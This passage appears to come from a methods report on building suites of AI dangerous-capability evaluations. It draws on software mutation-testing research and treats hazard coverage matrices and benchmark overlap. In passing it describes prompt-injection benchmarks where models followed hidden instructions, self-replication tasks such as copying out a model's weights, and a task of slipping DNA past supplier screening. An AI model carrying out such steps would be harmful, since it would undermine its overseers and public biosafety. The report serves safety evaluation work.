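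This is close to the problem of the ninth test, because the pairs show whether a stand-in measure rises when a useful test joins the suite. In 258 of the 480 pairs (54%), the useful test left statement coverage unchanged. Planted faults were a better guide. For 73% of the real faults, the useful test also caught planted faults that the first suite had missed. Another 10% of the real faults would have required new or stronger kinds of planted fault. Just et al. attribute the other 17% to inherent limits of the method.

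A team that kept only tests that caught new planted faults would therefore have rejected a useful test for about a quarter of these real faults. That error rate is substantial, though relying on coverage would probably have been worse. The comparison is rough because the coverage figure counts pairs of test suites, while the planted-fault figure counts real faults.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues challenged this support for planted faults in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). They used 231 real faults from the same five Java programs, and faults from four C programs. For each Java fault, they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew thousands of random suites at each of 20 sizes. Suites with higher mutation scores were clearly more likely to catch the real fault when size varied, but the correlation was weak or negligible among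 suites of the same size. They concluded that suite size was responsible for the apparent relation.

Papadakis and colleagues also report two findings more favorable to planted faults. Suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Fewer than 1% of the planted faults behaved like the real faults under study, so irrelevant ones added a lot of noise to the mutation score. They therefore recommend using planted faults to guide improvements to a suite, despite the weak correlations.

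### Why a strong relation can produce a small correlation

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, returned to the same 231 Java faults to settle the dispute. The eight authors include people from three of the four earlier studies, but nobody from Papadakis and colleagues' team. Much of their explanation is statistical.

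A suite either catches a particular fault or misses it, while its mutation score can take many values. The correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a normally distributed score can't reach 1. If a proportion p of the suites catch the fault, the highest possible correlation is:

highest correlation = φ(z) / √(p × (1 − p))

Here z is the value with a proportion p of the area under the standard normal curve to its right, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. The result is about 0.8 when half the suites catch the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. It approaches zero as that share approaches 100%, because there are hardly any failures left for the score to predict.

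Closure-100, for example, is a real fault in a JavaScript compiler. Its pool has 6,068 tests, 23 of which catch the fault. A random suite of 10% of the pool, about 607 tests, leaves out any one of the 23 with probability 0.9. It leaves out all 23 with probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%, so 91% of such suites catch the fault. At that rate, the highest possible correlation is 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.31, which most researchers would call weak if they compared it with a maximum of 1.

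| Suite size as a share of the pool | Suites that catch the fault | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 98% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Chen and colleagues report the observed correlations, and the other figures follow from their formulas. The observed correlation falls by almost three quarters from the first row to the last, but it is between 55% and 59% of the maximum in every row, so the relation between mutation score and fault detection may be about equally strong at all four sizes.

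That ratio is only a rough guide, because the true maximum depends on how the scores are distributed. For another fault, Lang-51, the formula gives a maximum of 0.47 at the 5% size, but the observed correlation was 0.57.

Lang-51 is also evidence against the idea that suite size creates a false relation. If it did, fixing the size should weaken the correlation for every fault. Only one test in the pool catches Lang-51, and the correlation was 0.39 when suite size varied between 0 and 20% of the pool. It rose to between 0.57 and 0.70 when size was fixed at 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. At the other extreme, 42% of the tests in the pool for Chart-24 catch that fault. Every sampled suite of a fixed size caught it, so Chen and colleagues recorded the correlation as zero. Correlations differ so much between faults like these that their average is a poor guide to any one of them.

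They also object to holding size fixed. Developers write tests to exercise more of the program's behavior rather than to reach a particular number, and larger suites are the result. If aiming for better coverage leads developers to write more tests, and those tests catch more faults, then comparing only suites of equal size leaves out part of the benefit. The correlations can't show whether this account is right or whether size is a separate cause.

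The statistical explanation works well for the study by Papadakis and colleagues, but it doesn't explain the results of Inozemtseva and Holmes. They measured success as the percentage of planted faults caught, so the limit for yes-or-no outcomes doesn't apply. Only the objection to random suites of fixed size applies to their study, and their finding that coverage is a poor indicator of how thoroughly a suite checks the code it runs still seems sound.

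### Choosing tests by coverage and then by planted faults

Chen and colleagues then compared ways of building a test suite. In the coverage method, a program goes through the developers' tests in random order and keeps a test only if it covers something new. In the mutation method, it keeps a test only if it catches a planted fault that the suite has missed so far. They ran each method 100 times for each of the 231 faults and compared the results with random suites of the same size.

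The coverage and mutation methods both beat random selection. Until there was nothing left to cover, the coverage method was on average at least as good as the mutation method at the same suite size, even though catching a fault is a stricter requirement than running a line. A likely reason is that a test can catch a new planted fault in code the suite already runs, whereas the coverage method keeps choosing tests that run new code.

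But the coverage method runs out of things to cover much sooner. When it did, Chen and colleagues either started another round of coverage from scratch and added those tests to the suite, or switched to planted faults. At every stage of building the suite, switching gave a better chance of catching the real fault than repeating coverage, using planted faults from the start, or selecting tests at random.

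They also measured how shrinking a suite that catches the real fault affects detection. The smaller suite usually still caught the real fault if it caught all the same planted faults, but detection fell substantially if it only preserved coverage. Dropping a test because another one covers the same code is therefore risky, and dropping an AI evaluation because another one covers the same hazard may be risky for the same reason.

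Chen and colleagues also introduce probabilistic coupling, which estimates how well a planted fault represents a particular real one. They take the tests that catch the planted fault and calculate the share that also catch the real one. If four tests catch the planted fault and three of them catch the real one, the coupling is 0.75. For a set of planted faults, they use the highest value, because most planted faults are unrelated to any given real one. Across the 231 faults, these values came close to the detection rates from the full simulations and took much less computing.

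A high value shows that the set contains at least one planted fault that would lead testers to the real fault, but a suite with a mutation score of 95% could still miss that planted fault.

### Test suites written by AI models

Most of this evidence comes from tests that people wrote. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the earlier analyses with 101,123 tests that 11 AI models wrote for 318 Java methods, each with a known bug and a corrected version.

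When the AI models wrote tests from the corrected code, the number of tests in a suite had little to do with whether it could catch the bug. Across models, average branch coverage and average mutation score each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs caught, although this comparison has only 13 data points (11 models, two of which ran in two modes). Among suites from the same model, the correlations were weak. The scores could therefore help someone choose which model should write the tests, but they were little help in choosing between two suites from that model.

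When the AI models wrote tests from the buggy code, coverage was a poor guide in every comparison. For example, one method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal even if the program stored them in different formats. The buggy version returned "false" for such a pair, and the AI model wrote a test that required "false". That test runs the faulty code and adds to coverage, but it passes only if the bug is present. Zhao and colleagues could not use mutation analysis in this setting because it starts with tests that pass on the original program, and a test that exposes an existing bug fails on that program.

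*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,000 test suites that ten configurations of AI models wrote for 100 Python classes, using four prompts. Only 2,099 suites ran well enough to complete the mutation analysis. Among those, the mutation score, which is the share of planted faults a suite catches, had a correlation of 0.11 with line coverage and −0.31 with the number of tests.

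Coverage hardly varied here, so it had little chance of predicting which suites were good. The median suite in every group ran 100% of the lines.

The negative correlation with size comes from comparing different suites, written by different AI models for different classes. It does not mean that extra tests made a suite worse, since adding a test can't reduce the number of faults a suite catches. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking wrote 56 tests per suite on average and caught 94.3% of the planted faults. GPT-5.2 without reasoning wrote 16 and caught 93.3%. Each average covers only the classes for which that model's suite ran, but 40 more tests per suite came with a gain of only one percentage point.

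### How to use the three measures

The evidence supports using coverage to find gaps, planted faults to judge strength, and size only as a cost.

Coverage is most informative when it is low. An item that no test covers is a definite gap, and filling it is usually the best first step. Once every item has a test, coverage provides little further information, even though the suite may still check some items badly.

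Planted faults are more useful from then on. If a proposed test catches planted faults that the rest of the suite misses, that is a good reason to add it. Failing to catch any that the other tests miss is a weaker reason to reject it, because many useful tests in the study by Just and colleagues would have been rejected on that basis.

The number of tests is a poor measure even of the resources used, because what counts as one test is arbitrary. OpenAI's biorisk knowledge evaluation could count as one test or as 60 questions. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring running time directly and comparing methods that have the same time budget. For an AI evaluation, the resources would also include expert time and laboratory work.

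Suppose a suite covers 10 of the 12 items on a team's list and catches 14 of 20 planted faults. Test X would cover one of the missing items and catch one more planted fault. Test Y would cover no new items but catch four more faults.

| Stand-in | Now | With X | With Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Items covered | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Planted faults caught | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

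Counting tests gives a team no reason to prefer X or Y, and a team that looks only at coverage would see no value in Y. A team following the order that worked best for Chen and colleagues would add X, cover the last item, and then add Y. But their result is an average over many faults, so a team might reasonably start with Y if it were much cheaper or if the missing items were unlikely to matter.

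### What does not carry over to AI evaluations

None of these studies tested dangerous-capability evaluations, but the limit on correlations is mathematical, so it applies to those evaluations too. If nearly every AI model in a sample has the same yes-or-no outcome, the correlation between evaluation scores and that outcome will be small, however good the evaluation is. The other results depend on features of software that AI evaluations lack.

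A program can generate 230,000 planted faults automatically, but planting an ability in an AI model takes separate work each time, so a team may have only ten. If a suite catches eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%, even if the ten are a fair sample. An increase from eight to nine would therefore be very weak evidence that a new evaluation had improved the suite.

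Planted abilities may also be easier or harder to detect than real ones. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) found that automatically generated faults were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. An ability that researchers plant in an AI model is more like a fault planted by hand. We can't assume that the same difference holds for abilities, but if it does, a suite's score on planted abilities would understate its performance on real ones.

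Before mutation analysis, an engineer also confirms that the tests pass on the original program, so any new failure must come from the planted fault. The equivalent for AI is to start with a model that lacks the ability to be planted. This is becoming harder for the less advanced hazards. GPT-6 Astra was already above the threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests of help to novices, so planting a novice-level ability in it would show little about whether those tests can detect one.

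The coverage results depend on a list of items taken from source code. A team that writes its own list of hazards can raise its coverage by leaving out the difficult ones.

The software researchers could check their stand-ins against real faults because developers had found those faults, fixed them and kept records. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 apparent bug fixes and kept the 357 that they could reproduce and isolate. The collection contains only faults that somebody noticed, so it can't show how well any stand-in predicts the detection of faults that everyone missed. Evaluators of AI models have far fewer confirmed cases, and they hope that the hazards that worry them most are never confirmed in use.

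## Mapping the suite against the hazards it should cover

A coverage matrix lets outsiders check a team's list of hazards. Its rows are the steps that lead to a harm, its columns are the conditions under which a model might help with those steps, and each cell lists the evaluations that test that combination.

### Building the matrix

Mapping starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what the AI model would contribute. The threat model should fit the verdict that the suite supports. For example, a verdict on OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology needs a threat model about novices, while a verdict on "Critical" needs one about experts or a model that works by itself.

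The team should also write down which threats it leaves out and why, so that outsiders can tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, gave Microsoft 25% for its coverage of risks known from the literature. Microsoft tracks weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, but according to the assessment, it needs stronger reasons for leaving out persuasion and loss of control.

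Next, the team breaks each threat model into steps that an attacker or an autonomous system would have to complete. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes RepliBench, a benchmark that does this for self-replication. Its 86 tasks cover steps such as copying out a model's weights, setting the model up on other computers and keeping it running there. A list with several levels is easier to check for gaps. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse biological requests, sorts risks into sets, themes and categories, and its developers used that hierarchy to find and fill gaps.

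The columns list the conditions that could change the result:

- **User skill.** The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, as *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) describes it, records the attacker's level of capability along with each task.
- **Tools.** *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tests models that can use biological design software, because earlier tests measured what models could recall and left the effect of such software unmeasured.
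- **Safeguards.** The tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) ran with OpenAI's biological content filters off, so they belong in a different column from tests of the filtered product.

Finally, the team marks how strongly the suite covers each cell. Li and colleagues give a benchmark a primary mark for a risk it is explicitly designed to test, and a secondary mark if some of its cases only touch on the risk. For dangerous capabilities, a scale based on what the model has to do is more useful. A cell could get 0 if no evaluation tests it, 1 if the model only has to answer questions about the step or do part of it, and 2 if the model has to complete the step under the stated condition and the scoring checks the result.

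### A small matrix for biology

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes five broad stages of biological misuse from OpenAI's work: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The table below combines these stages with three conditions and places the eight biology tests on OpenAI's October list. The placements are illustrative. A real team would place individual questions rather than whole tests, since a set of 60 questions on specialist know-how could cover several stages.

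| Broad stage | Model advises a novice | Model helps an expert | Model works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Knowledge test (1) | Four prediction tests (1) | 0 |
| Acquisition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Magnification | Three troubleshooting tests (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Formulation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eight tests fill three of the 15 cells, and no cell scores a 2, because the model never completes a whole stage. Gaps like these are common. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that most existing tests measure ideation and parts of magnification, while formulation and release have no agreed evaluations for AI.

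Of the three exploratory tests from November, Bio-Probe would go into the cell that already holds four prediction tests. EUREKA-Bench would probably go there too, but it calls for a new computational method, so it might raise the cell's mark from 1 to 2 if the threat model requires such methods. Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory would fill the empty cell for magnification by a model working alone. Judged only on coverage, it is the best of the three, although it would help much more with the verdict on "Critical" than with the one on "High".

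Some empty cells matter more than others. In acquisition, formulation and release, the barriers are mainly physical or depend on hands-on skill, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, so a model that only writes text may have less to contribute there. A team that accepts this argument should give the cell a low weight and record the reason in it. That reason may no longer hold once models control laboratory equipment.

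Researchers also disagree about how much help with a single step matters. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which maps a biological model's abilities to steps in an attack, describes both positions. Some researchers hold that a biological tool adds meaningful risk only if it changes the whole chain of steps by itself. Sandberg and Nelson argued in 2020 that easing several steps raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain.

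Arithmetic supports Sandberg and Nelson, at least when no step is impossible. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each, so the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises the chance to 80% on two of the steps, the attack succeeds 8% of the time, more than twice as often, even though neither improvement looks dramatic on its own. A suite that tests only one of those two steps would measure only part of the change.

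### Coverage by stage in cyber and biology

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) built such a map at Google DeepMind, described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They divided each attack into the seven stages of a standard model, from studying the target to carrying out the final objective. They then used incident records and expert estimates to help find the bottlenecks, the stages where attackers need the most time, effort or skill.

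They tested the bottlenecks with 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11 of them:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security, such as avoiding detection | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Reconnaissance | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues point out that exploitation receives much of the attention in cyber evaluations, while evasion and persistence receive little. A suite of only exploitation challenges would have produced a success rate of 6% and left out the skill at which the model did best.

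The results are outdated, since the model is far behind current ones and each attempt allowed only 30 commands. The groups of challenges were also probably small, as one success in 16 would give the figure for exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax, so the difference may partly reflect the format. Their list of 32 representative techniques is also uneven, with eight under exploitation and three under installation, the stage at which an attacker secures a lasting foothold.

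A matrix of stages also needs a row for the complete attack. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) reported that two versions of the model could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. Tests of separate stages would have missed that limit, while a test of only the complete attack would have missed the partial abilities, which could still help a skilled human.

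*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three tasks that correspond to steps on one path to obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence. An AI agent designs DNA fragments that a laboratory can join together, tries to get a sequence past the screening that DNA suppliers use, and programs a robot to assemble fragments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves other steps untested. They list six relevant abilities, including buying materials and analyzing data, and the three tasks exercise only two of the six. An agent can also do most of the work in all three tasks by writing code, so the tasks cover different steps under similar conditions.

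The robot task deserves a stronger mark than the other two because Liu and colleagues checked it in a laboratory. They gave the model o4-mini-high photographs of the robot's deck and any error messages, and its scripts assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. The model did better there than in the simulation, where it didn't always check its own work, so the simulation understated what it could do with a little feedback.

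A model's refusals can leave a hazard untested even when the suite includes a task for it. Liu and colleagues ran eight models on the three tasks, which should have given 24 scores. On the screening task, three models refused every attempt and a fourth refused 90% of them, so the results include only 20 scores. The paper's statement that all tested models beat the median human expert on all three tasks can't apply to the four missing scores. Each model should therefore have its own coverage matrix, filled in after the run, that marks refusals separately from failures.

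### What public benchmarks cover

Coverage counts can also compare existing tests with a regulator's list. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, lists abilities and tendencies that developers should consider when assessing severe risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 abilities and nine tendencies from the Code with 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks had appeared in major developers' reports, and the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, was a newer set of expert questions.

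Experts first labeled a sample of 597 questions with the abilities and tendencies each one tested. Prandi and colleagues then tried three AI models as judges and used the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. The model's agreement with the experts beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

| Ability in the Code | Questions |
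|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of media | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication, self-improvement or self-modification | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Hallucination and social bias took up most of the rest. Even the large counts can overstate coverage. Most of the questions counted under "several kinds of media" come from MMLU, a collection of academic exam questions, and describe diagrams or other visual material in words, so they don't test whether a model can process images or sound.

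When Prandi and colleagues grouped the counts into four broad risks, harmful manipulation appeared to have 88% coverage. Nearly all of that comes from questions about hallucination, bias and media, which the category's definition includes and most benchmarks already measure. Only the 642 questions in the table, about 0.3% of the collection, concern manipulation itself.

The expert check also provides little evidence about the rarest abilities. At the rates the judge found, the 597 sampled questions would contain on average about 0.1 questions on offensive cyber. The sample could show that the judge recognized common topics, but it almost certainly contained too few dangerous questions to show how often the judge missed them. The judge could have missed a few relevant questions for the abilities where it counted zero, though hardly enough to change the overall picture.

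*Bench-2-CoP* audited public benchmarks, most of which were not designed to measure dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues note that companies also commission specialized, often confidential evaluations, which the paper did not examine. Its count of 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities therefore doesn't cover OpenAI's private suite, whose biorisk knowledge test alone has 60 questions. The count does show that an outsider can't establish coverage from the general benchmarks that companies publish.

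Public benchmarks have since filled some of the gaps. Li and colleagues list six from 2025 and 2026 on autonomy and control, including tests of self-replication and of avoiding oversight. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four main risks, which include loss of control, and described the coverage as uneven.

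These items mainly measure whether a model behaves harmfully, while a separate index measures its general ability. A model that refuses a request can score well regardless of its capabilities, so these items can't simply fill the empty cells of a capability matrix.

Emmerson and colleagues also tested each item under several wordings and in simulated workplaces. When they took the lowest score for each item instead of the average, the 18 models' safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Some of that fall is inevitable because the lowest of several noisy scores is always below their average. A human reviewer also judged that only 83% of the sampled rewrites preserved the original harm. Still, a test that uses one wording under one condition covers a hazard less well than a full cell suggests.

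### When a filled cell is poorly tested

Li and colleagues show how a large count can hide this weakness. They marked 40 benchmarks of AI agents against ten kinds of risk. Nine mainly address risks from several agents interacting, such as collusion, which is more than for any other risk. But all nine run in sandboxes, isolated settings that often use artificial tools, and all give the agents a fixed and limited set of tools. Splitting the count by these two conditions leaves most of the cells empty:

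| Setting | Limited tools | Open tools or independent planning |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 9 | 0 |
| Real tools in isolation, or live systems | 0 | 0 |

A smaller benchmark that gave agents real tools would add more coverage than a tenth benchmark of the same kind, which would cover no new condition. None of the nine benchmarks measures whether one agent's error spreads through a system of agents in real use, so even the filled cell has gaps.

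Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks. Two of these, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden instructions in every case on AgentDojo and in none on InjecAgent. The two benchmarks match on four of the six features of method that Li and colleagues recorded, including the source of the attack and the limits on tools. A matrix with those features as columns could therefore place them side by side, but a team that ran only one would get a misleading answer about prompt injection as a whole.

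The marks are the first author's judgments, which three AI models then checked for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates reliability because the models saw the existing marks. Having two people fill in the matrix separately would be a better check.

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule. It treated the safety claims in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as a specification and checked whether an existing benchmark tested each claim. Three researchers compared claims with individual prompts on the same topic, and they counted a prompt only if at least two of them agreed that the model's answer would be evidence about the claim.

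Of the 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias, 29 could be tested by prompting the model. Only 17 of those had a relevant prompt among the 97 taken from the benchmark. Someone who matched tests to claims by topic would have thought the other 12 were covered too.

Even this method leaves room for dispute. One claim was based on a test of answers to ambiguous questions and ended with the statement that the model does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Moshood and colleagues matched it with requests for offensive slurs, but a critic could reasonably say the original claim was narrower.

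The researchers also varied the prompts to look for failures. Automatic judges flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original prompt but seemed to comply with a variant. The researchers confirmed only 19 of these cases, but those 19 contradicted six of the nine covered claims that a refusal test could address.

These claims don't concern dangerous capabilities, but the same method would work for claims that do. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets could become a row in a cyber matrix. The team would then ask which test involved a hardened target, whether the model had to act alone, and what would have counted as success. A test of finding vulnerabilities would not cover that row, although it belongs to the same risk category.

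### Hazards that nobody listed

The main objection to a coverage matrix is that it contains only hazards that somebody foresaw, so a team could fill every cell and still miss an ability that nobody had imagined. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this objection by sorting 210 safety benchmarks by how well people recognize and understand the risks each one tests.

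| Kind of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Verified risks that people already watch for | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Behaviors that people expect but do not yet understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented elsewhere that safety testing overlooks | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviors that nobody foresaw | 2 |

The figure of two is low partly by definition. Once a behavior has a fixed test, it is already known, so only methods for discovering behaviors can belong in the last group. One of the two used language models to generate large numbers of evaluations and look for unexpected patterns in the answers. The other let models interact in games. Counting benchmarks also doesn't measure open-ended exploration in other forms, such as private testing by experts.

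Yu and colleagues recommend more such exploration. Programs can repeatedly alter prompts, groups of agents can interact under stress, and outsiders can submit failures that the original testers didn't consider. These methods can find behaviors that a fixed list omits, but altering known prompts mostly explores behaviors similar to known risks. A person or scoring rule must also recognize a new behavior as dangerous.

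Other gaps are easier to close because someone has already foreseen the hazard. The five benchmarks on "unknown knowns" draw on problems that researchers in other parts of machine learning have studied for years, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data. A team can search those fields for hazards to add to its matrix. Practical choices can remove a known hazard from the list. *DRYLAB-Bench*, for example, kept only scenarios for which matching laboratory measurements already existed. This made scoring cheap and safe but left out hazards without such data. A matrix should still list those hazards and mark them as untested. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks, or 34%, state which risks they leave out.

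Two teams can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by writing their lists separately. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of all relevant hazards, there are 25 in total, since 15 is 60% of 25. The two lists contain 23 different hazards, so about two are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the method is more useful if the teams come from different fields.

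Exploration doesn't fit neatly into a cell, so the team should record it separately, with the hours spent, the methods used and any new hazards found. Each new hazard gets a row and, where possible, a repeatable test. If the latest round of exploration added several rows, the percentage of filled cells is a poor guide to how many hazards the suite would detect.

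## Measuring overlap between evaluations

Evaluations in different cells of a coverage matrix can give nearly the same information about a model, and results from evaluations in the same cell can disagree completely, as they did for AgentDojo and InjecAgent. To measure overlap, researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Public leaderboards supply large tables like this, so most of the evidence concerns general benchmarks rather than dangerous-capability evaluations.

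### Correlation, factors and effective dimensionality

Suppose five models have taken three tests. The table gives each model's rank, with 1 for the highest score.

| Model | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The simplest measure of overlap is the rank correlation between two tests. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks:

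rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Tests A and B differ only in the order of the last two models, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The correlation is 0.3 between A and C and 0.4 between B and C. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures a test's redundancy as its average correlation with the others. That gives 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.35 for C.

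Factor analysis looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain all the correlations at once. With a single factor, it treats each score as:

score = loading × hidden ability + a part specific to the test

If the scores have equal spread, a test with a loading of 0.8 shares 0.8², or 64%, of its variance with the factor, and the other 36% is specific to the test. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied factor analysis to 60 models and 44 tasks and found eight factors. Their method treats variance specific to one task as noise. That is reasonable for summarizing what models are good at, but in a suite of dangerous-capability evaluations, this variance may reflect a hazard that only one test can reveal.

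Effective dimensionality reduces the whole table to one number. It starts from principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the test scores, chosen so that the first captures as much variance as possible, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of these components:

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The result is 1 if one component captures all the variance, and k if k components share it equally. In the example, the three variances are about 2.12, 0.79 and 0.09. They add up to 3 and their squares to 5.12, so the effective dimensionality is 9/5.12, or about 1.8. When the scores have equal spread, a shortcut for the denominator is the number of tests plus twice the sum of the squared correlations, which here is 3 + 2 × (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.16) = 5.12.

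The shortcut also shows two weaknesses of effective dimensionality. First, squaring removes the sign, so a correlation of −0.9 lowers effective dimensionality as much as one of +0.9, even though tests that rank models in opposite orders are not duplicates. Second, adding a test can lower effective dimensionality. Tests A and C alone have an effective dimensionality of 4/2.18, or 1.83, and adding B reduces it to 1.76. Marginal detection can never be negative, so a fall in effective dimensionality is no reason to reject a test.

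### How much public benchmarks overlap

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, calculated effective dimensionality for 22 benchmarks, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. Some of the results differ sharply from what the benchmarks advertise:

| Benchmark | What it advertises | Level of the data | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | Six benchmark scores | Whole benchmarks | 1.7 |
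| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 20 categories of tool use | Single questions | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 14 academic subjects | Subjects | 1.1 |
| BigCodeBench | One kind of task, practical coding | Single questions | 29 |

Across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores on BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) had a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the leaderboard's effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests instruction following, changed it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark.

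The subject of a task was a poor guide to overlap. A sample of 100 BigCodeBench tasks that all used one software library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with 19 for a sample from seven libraries. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the variety to the logic of the tasks. If the same is true of hazard evaluations, asking the same kind of question about another pathogen would add less than changing what the model has to do.

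Pass/fail data inflate the figures for effective dimensionality, and a statistical correction roughly halves them. In BigCodeBench, only about eight components stood out from those in randomly shuffled data, and two or three held up when Sha and Zhao split the models into halves. The figures also depend on which models are included. BigCodeBench's figure fell from 29 with 153 models to 7 with 10. A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same ability, since current models may gain two separate abilities together.

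Removing an evaluation can also have little effect on average but change the results for individual models substantially. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leaderboard's top model fell to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. These changes matter to a company deciding whether to release a particular model, even if someone who wants a general picture of the field could ignore them.

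Factor analysis of general benchmarks gives similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, but at a loading of 0.76 the factor accounts for only 58% of a benchmark's variance, so the overlap can be well short of complete. The same paper describes a visual puzzle test whose scores had a correlation of just 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Its correlation with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract puzzles, was 0.87, although only six models had taken both.

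Measured overlap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variance over five benchmarks and 19 models. MMLU-Pro, which was not among the five, had a correlation of 0.04 with one of them, the coding test HumanEval.

Questions within a single test overlap as well. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) covers six safety benchmarks, including some that measure help with biological weapons. Its method estimates how informative each question is and chooses the next one to suit the model being tested. On some benchmarks, it needed only about a hundredth of the questions.

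Savings on that scale depend on what the shorter test is for. Zhang and colleagues studied models that handle images as well as text. They could drop at least half the questions from most benchmarks and still rank the models almost identically, but they needed more than 90% of the questions to predict the models' actual scores accurately. A capability threshold is a fixed score, so a shortened test that ranks models well may still place a model on the wrong side of it.

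### Do dangerous-capability scores only track general ability?

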